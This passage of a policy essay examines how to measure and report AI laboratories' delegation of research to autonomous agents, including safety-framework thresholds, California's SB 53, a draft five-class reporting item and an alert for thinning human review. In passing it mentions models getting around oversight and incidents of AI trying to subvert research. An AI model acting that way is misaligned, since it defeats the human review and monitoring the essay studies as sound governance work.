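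The conversation can easily be worth more. Suppose each idea takes a month to test and has a 10% chance of working, so a success takes ten months on average. If the model's advice raises the chance to 20%, a success takes five months on average, and the team progresses twice as fast. If monitoring took 10% of researchers' time, handing all of it to agents would make them only 1.11 times as fast. The bottleneck formula would miss the value of the conversation as well, because it measures how long each task takes and doesn't account for how a decision changes the amount of work that follows.

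One remedy is to multiply each job's autonomy weight by a second weight for its importance:

T = Σ (w × m × v)

where *w* is the autonomy weight, *v* is the amount of work and *m* is the importance of that type of task. This is sensible in principle, but *m* is hard to set. Staff can rate importance in advance, though the NanoGPT records suggest that impressive ideas and useful ones are often different. A laboratory can wait to see which work paid off, but then the figure arrives too late to warn anyone. A company that chooses both sets of weights could also produce almost any trend it liked.

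Using a few broad groups would avoid most of this. Kwa's model uses only two, low-stakes and high-stakes code. In one version, researchers start by dividing their coding time equally between the two, and AI then makes them 22.6 times as fast at low-stakes code and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes code. Total code rises eightfold and research output about 2.5-fold. Separate counts would show that most of the extra code was low-stakes. For research as a whole, a company could report delegation separately for deciding what to do, carrying it out and monitoring it. Epoch AI's six categories already allow roughly this division. Readers could then see that 5% of the decisions had been delegated, which a large rise in overnight monitoring would hide in a combined total.

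A task's importance also depends on what the measure is for. Watching a training run may contribute little to new ideas, but if an agent is the only one watching, its failure could let a dangerous fault go unnoticed. A weight suited to measuring research acceleration would therefore be too low for assessing oversight.

### A test that could settle the matter

A laboratory could test fairly directly which measure best tracks research automation. It would calculate tokens, unweighted human-equivalent time, hours saved, and the share of delegated work for each research team every month. It would fix all the weights before looking at any results, then compare each measure with the human time behind each research result and the amount of research the team produced.

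The outcome data must come from a source other than the usage logs. Hours saved already includes an estimate of the time people spent, so if the laboratory used the same estimate to calculate human time per result, the two measures would agree automatically. Payroll hours would be cruder but independent of that estimate. Counting a whole team's working hours also avoids the problem Becker and colleagues had with developers who ran several agents at once, because no one has to divide each person's time among simultaneous tasks.

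To measure research output, some teams could record how much computing power they need to reach a fixed target like the NanoGPT one. Outside experts could grade the other teams' results without knowing how much AI each team used. The laboratory would also record how much computing power each team received for experiments, since a team with twice as many chips may produce more regardless of how it works.

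The human-equivalent times need checking too. METR (2026) found in an analysis of coding-agent transcripts that a model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's own, though this is an early result based on only 34 examples. Errors of that size would partly cancel out over thousands of jobs if the estimates were too high about as often as too low, but not if they were consistently too high for one kind of work, such as long delegated tasks. The laboratory would therefore have to compare the model's estimates with people's for each autonomy level.

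AI use and research output are both growing at these companies, so almost any measure of use will rise alongside output, and comparing totals over time would prove very little. It would be more useful to compare teams and see whether those whose weighted measure rose most in a given month later needed less human time per result or produced more results. The laboratory would need to allow several months for the value of the research to become clear.

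Teams that choose to delegate may differ from the rest, for example because their tasks are easier to check. Random assignment would keep such differences from biasing the comparison. Asking people to give up AI would probably fail, as it did in METR's second trial, but a laboratory could randomly choose some teams to get larger agent budgets or looser permissions a few months before the others. With 40 teams, half given early access, a year of data would be roughly enough to distinguish an 11% gain from a 19% gain, if each team's monthly output varied independently by about 30% around its average.

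The laboratory would then check which series best predicted the outcomes in teams whose data it had not used to set the weights. If hours saved predicted human time per result and tokens didn't, weighting would have tracked automation better than volume. It could still fail to track acceleration, if the teams that saved the most time produced no more research than others. If unweighted human-equivalent time predicted both outcomes as well as hours saved did, the improvement over tokens would have come from measuring time instead of tokens, not from the weights. The laboratory could then stop grading autonomy for these two purposes, though it would still need the grades to know how much work nobody had supervised.

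## Writing the distinction into reporting rules

A laboratory could run that test and keep the results to itself. To get any warning, a government would need every leading laboratory to report how autonomous its AI work is, using the same definitions. The companies' own safety frameworks are a useful starting point because they already draw a rough distinction between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them.

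### Helpers, substitutes and pace

A safety framework is a published policy in which a company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promises stronger safeguards for models that cross them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold. The table paraphrases the thresholds that concern AI research. Google DeepMind's thresholds come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), while Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's "High" threshold.

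| Threshold | What the AI can do, or has done | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Has the same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Helper |
| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substitute, or pace |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Pace |
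| Google, automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Substitute |
| Anthropic | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pace |

Only OpenAI's High threshold describes a helper, and even this helper would do delegated work. A researcher with a mid-career engineer as an assistant sets a goal and lets the engineer choose the steps. A model could therefore reach the threshold by taking over most of what engineers do, as long as researchers still decided what to try. OpenAI's term "research intern" similarly means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built such a system.

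Google draws the distinction most clearly, and recommends stronger protection against theft for a model that can replace a research team than for one that has only sped up progress. But its automation threshold is very high. Google would not reach it if agents' share of the work rose from 10% to 90%, if they did 95% of every team's work, or if they did all of it at ten times the cost of people.

Anthropic's threshold measures pace alone, so a laboratory could cross it with little delegation, or delegate nearly everything and stay below it.

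A record of work at each autonomy level would help a company decide whether it had reached a threshold. Google already lets itself use evidence of its own progress, as well as model tests, to decide this, because it considers outsiders unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does. However, it aims to inform governments only when a model crosses a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which is late for a warning. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting its framework in August.

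### What existing law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to the subject. As Chan and colleagues explain, each large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries could include figures on autonomy, but the Act doesn't require any. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does mention autonomy, as it includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but this concerns harmful acts and doesn't help classify ordinary research work as assisted or delegated.

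New York's RAISE Act has much the same core requirements as California's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create serious risks. The code calls for companies to assess what a model could do, rather than record what agents have done. None of the three requires a company to report how much of its research was assisted and how much was delegated.

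OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California's law and the EU code, shows how little the law covers this subject. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but none for AI self-improvement. The helper and substitute thresholds therefore appear only in the company's voluntary policy.

The laws also contain no mechanism for proactively verifying that laboratories follow their own frameworks, according to policy analyst Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that, in the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, outside organisations helped evaluate biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside the company evaluated self-improvement. The post calls for independent bodies to decide whether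 a model has crossed the threshold.

### Proposals for mandatory tracking

OpenAI has itself asked for a legal duty. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, would require the largest developers to do the following:

- publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, with trade secrets removed
- share measurements of that progress with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models
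- let assessors whom CAISI has certified evaluate those measurements periodically
- hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks

The periodic assessments matter most for automated research. A laboratory can use a model internally for months before release, so a government that tests models only at release could miss most of the change.

The blueprint leaves the choice of measurements to CAISI. Until CAISI chooses, a company could truthfully report progress as a count of tokens or agent hours. A measure could use the distinction that Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, draws in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He separates fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems drive each new generation independently, from AI that speeds up parts of the research. The essay states that only the second is happening today.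 That is probably right, but a government needs to see movement between the two, and a yes-or-no answer about full autonomy would stay at "no" until very late.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, although they look like a list. In autonomy reporting, for example, companies can't file comparable reports until someone has defined the classes, and assessors can't check the reports until they have access to the records. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements, but someone would still need to write them.

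Chan and colleagues give governments different advice, recommending systems for confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. The measures they consider most promising are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI tried to subvert research, how computing power is divided between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. None of these directly measures delegation. Spending on computing, for example, also rises when a company trains a larger model. But company accounts already record computing and spending, so these records are useful for checking a report on autonomy.

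### A draft reporting item

A workable rule could require each large developer to file a quarterly report of all the work that went into developing, training and testing its models. The illustrative draft below uses invented figures and divides the work into five classes.

| Class | Definition | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nobody used AI | 30% | 18% |
| Assisted | A person directed each step | 50% | 42% |
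| Delegated, read | An agent chose the steps, and a person read the result closely before anyone used it | 12% | 16% |
| Delegated, unclear | An agent chose the steps, and a person approved the result but may not have read it | 5% | 10% |
| Delegated, unread | An agent chose the steps, and no person read the result | 3% | 14% |

The unit is human-equivalent time. The company would also report the hours people spent on each class of work, so that readers could work out how much time AI saved. It would describe how it estimates human-equivalent time and recalculate the previous four quarters whenever the method changes.

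The rule would not weight the five percentages, since readers could apply their own weights. The company would also break the percentages down by Epoch AI's six categories of research work.

For each class, the company would also record the four components of autonomy separately (goal, steps, chance to step in, and check). Those records matter for jobs like the weekend script, which counts as assisted even though nobody watched it run. Reporting the hours that agents ran unattended on a separate line would account for the oversight risk.

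Finally, an outside assessor would grade a random sample of 400 pieces of work by hand, without seeing the company's grades. Each piece's chance of selection would be proportional to its length. Grading each piece would include a short conversation with the person responsible. If the true delegated share were 40%, the sample estimate would usually be within five percentage points of it. At an hour per piece, the check would take one assessor ten working weeks.

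### An alert that combines two signals

In the invented laboratory, the delegated share doubled from 20% to 40% in six months. That may be harmless if review kept up. But suppose people spent 800 hours reviewing 4,000 delegated changes in the first quarter and the same 800 hours reviewing 8,000 in the third, so the time per change fell from 12 minutes to six. A rule could trigger an alert if, within six months, the delegated share at least doubles and review time per change falls by at least half.

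A rise in the delegated share and a drop in review time can each have an innocent explanation, but those explanations are less likely when both happen together. A large code migration can double the delegated share, though reviewers who were keeping up would still spend about as long on each change. Better review tools can halve review time, but they wouldn't by themselves lead agents to take over more of the work. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar pairing, in which AI takes a larger part in high-stakes decisions while its work shows more defects.

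Published figures are enough to check only the condition on delegation. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%, which would easily satisfy it. DeepMind's rise from 7.5% to 11.9% in autonomous changes would not. Neither company publishes review times, so nobody outside can tell whether Anthropic would have triggered the full alert.

Human review became thinner as output doubled at the business software company that He and colleagues studied, but the company does no frontier AI research. An alert would therefore be evidence that supervision is getting thinner, but would not establish whether AI progress is getting faster. The sensible response is to ask the laboratory questions and perhaps send an assessor, not to stop its work automatically.

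The condition on delegation also needs two changes. A share above 50% can't double, so the alert would stop working just as delegation became normal. A rule could therefore also count a halving of the share of work that people do or direct. A rise in delegation from 60% to 80% would qualify, because people's share falls from 40% to 20%. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% shouldn't count, so the rule also needs a minimum delegated share, such as 5%.

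A harder problem is that the most important change could be small. Chan and colleagues point out that research might be almost fully automated and still depend on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. If that activity takes 3% of the work, handing it to agents might raise the delegated share only from 90% to 93%, yet progress could speed up dramatically. The breakdown by category would reveal this change only if someone looked at the "Decide" category separately. A government could set a much lower trigger for that category, such as a rise of two percentage points.

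### Changing the figure without changing the work

Companies may understate automation because they fear government intervention, as Chan and colleagues warn. The draft item gives them several ways to do it.

Adding approvals is probably the easiest way to game the distinction. A company could require an engineer to approve every overnight change in the morning, which would move work out of the unread class even if nobody read any more of it. Comparing approval times with the length of each change would catch engineers who approve forty changes in a minute, but not those who wait before approving. To catch them, an assessor could ask people to explain a few of the changes they had approved, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. But approval times also reveal individual engineers' working habits, which managers could use in performance reviews, and an engineer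 who explains a change may have to describe an unpublished method. The rule could forbid the use of approval times in performance reviews and require assessors to keep what they learn confidential.

A company could split long tasks to get around any rule that counts tasks or sets a minimum size. Under a rule that covered only delegated tasks longer than two hours, it could turn an eight-hour task into sixteen half-hour ones and report nothing. The draft item has no minimum size and adds up hours, so splitting wouldn't change the five percentages. It would still affect the alert, because cutting each change in two halves the review minutes per change. Dividing review time by the human-equivalent hours of delegated work avoids this. If the invented laboratory delegated 100,000 hours' worth of work in each quarter, review fell from 2.4 minutes per delegated hour to 1.2, however the company divided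 its changes. To confirm that the pieces belong together, an assessor would have to trace them to a common project, which would reveal what the laboratory is working on. Coded project names would hide much of this.

Relabelling is harder to spot because the line between assisted and delegated work requires judgement. An agent could write a ten-step plan, an engineer could approve it with one click, and the company could claim that a person had directed each step. The company could also adjust its classifier until borderline sessions came out as assisted. The outside sample is the main defence. If the company reported a delegated share of 30% and the true share was 40%, a sample of 400 would reveal a discrepancy almost every time. Sampling is also the most intrusive check, because transcripts can contain research secrets and employees' private remarks. Assessors could read them on the company's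 premises and take away only their grades. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that such arrangements are possible.

A company could also move delegated work to tools that it doesn't log, though gaps can arise innocently, as they do in OpenAI's usage figures. To find missing work, an assessor could compare the tokens in reported sessions with all the tokens that the company's servers produced for staff. If the servers produced 100 billion and the sessions account for 80 billion, a fifth of the tokens are missing from the reports. Some laboratories already have the necessary records. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors everything that its Astra models do with tools in internal use.

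Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for that monitoring at about 20%. Most of that is presumably used by AI that reads the agents' work and looks for misbehaviour, so counting tokens alone should take far less. The comparison would still miss a model that staff downloaded and ran on the research chips, where it could pass for an experiment. Finding it would require a breakdown of what the chips were doing. Chan and colleagues rate such data as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and priorities to competitors. The assessor could therefore see the breakdown but report only the percentage of use that the sessions account for.

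### When a high figure is good for business

Investors and customers create the opposite incentive. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about the company's business, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday to support the argument that better models make more work worth paying for. A higher figure would support that argument better, though nothing suggests that OpenAI inflated this one.

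A company that wanted to report a high figure could leave agents running on jobs nobody needs, overestimate how long people would have taken, or label closely directed work as delegated. The hand-checked sample would catch the false labels, and timing people on a few of the same tasks would test the estimates. Payroll records are another easy check. If a company claims that agents have taken over half its research, but its researchers work as many hours as before and produce about the same amount, the claim needs explaining. Headcounts by team can reveal strategy and salaries are sensitive, but total hours reveal little.

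The two incentives can also restrain each other. A rule could require a company to make any public claim about AI's share of its research match its confidential report, or to explain the difference. A company that understated delegation to the government would then have to give up an impressive figure in its marketing, and one that exaggerated to investors would have to tell the government the same thing and accept the resulting attention.

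### Who should see the reports

OpenAI wants companies to track their progress publicly, while Chan and colleagues would keep much of the most useful data confidential. Publishing industry-wide totals is a compromise, but it works poorly with so few companies. If three companies of equal size each delegate 10% of their work and one then increases its share to 40%, the average rises only to 20%, and the public can't tell whether one company changed a lot or all three changed a little. Totals also weaken confidentiality, because each company can subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two.

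A better rule would set the level of disclosure for each field separately. The five percentages could be public, since Anthropic already publishes something close to them without obvious harm to its business. The breakdown by research category and the review times could go to the government in confidence, and the alert would be based on those individual reports. Transcripts and project names would stay with the company, where assessors could inspect them.

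Inspection also requires qualified inspectors. Lehane announced OpenAI's support for two California bills that would help. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026. An auditor that earns most of its income from one laboratory would have a reason to accept generous grades, so independence matters at least as much as technical skill.

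### The case against a rule

Definitions of autonomy could go out of date within a year or two. Suppose a research director gives a goal to one agent, which manages 200 others for a month and hands back a ten-page summary. The director reads the summary carefully but none of the code. The draft item would probably put this work in the same unread class as a typo correction that nobody looked at. If most research were done this way, the five classes would no longer make useful distinctions. Chan and colleagues expect any set of metrics to need updating. Ball sees some merit in laws that leave the standards open, because nobody yet knows which standards are best.

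A legislature could reduce this problem by putting only the duty to report in the law and letting an agency maintain the classes. When the agency changed a definition, companies would report under both the old and new versions for two quarters. The agency could also use the records of the four components to regroup earlier work. But it would need enough technical staff to notice when a definition had stopped working, and OpenAI's blueprint treats building up CAISI's expertise as the first job.

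A fixed weight could do more damage, because people would work around it. If the law used an index that counted unread work as 1 and read work as 0.5, and restricted companies above a certain total, a laboratory could lower its index by having reviewers skim everything. Their 800 hours would then go equally to trivial and risky changes, so oversight would get worse even though the index improved. A legal minimum for human involvement, which Chan and colleagues say policymakers may consider, would create the same pressure. Leaving out the weights removes much of that pressure, though the alert would still give companies some reason to stretch review times.

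Critics could also object that the reports would arrive too late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most such metrics record automation that has already happened. If a quarterly report takes a month to prepare, the government learns in late April about a change that began in January. At Anthropic, a large part of the rise in the share of work that Claude led would fit within a four-month period. Monthly figures for the two alert signals would shorten the delay, but the data would be noisier and produce more false alarms.

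These are good reasons not to write a cap or a score into law, but weaker reasons to oppose a duty to report the distribution, since the companies already collect much of the data and a poor definition can be replaced. A government could test these objections by asking the three companies to complete the draft item for a past quarter, without penalties, and having two assessors grade the same sample. If the assessors often disagreed about which work was delegated, the definitions would need revising before any alert depended on them.
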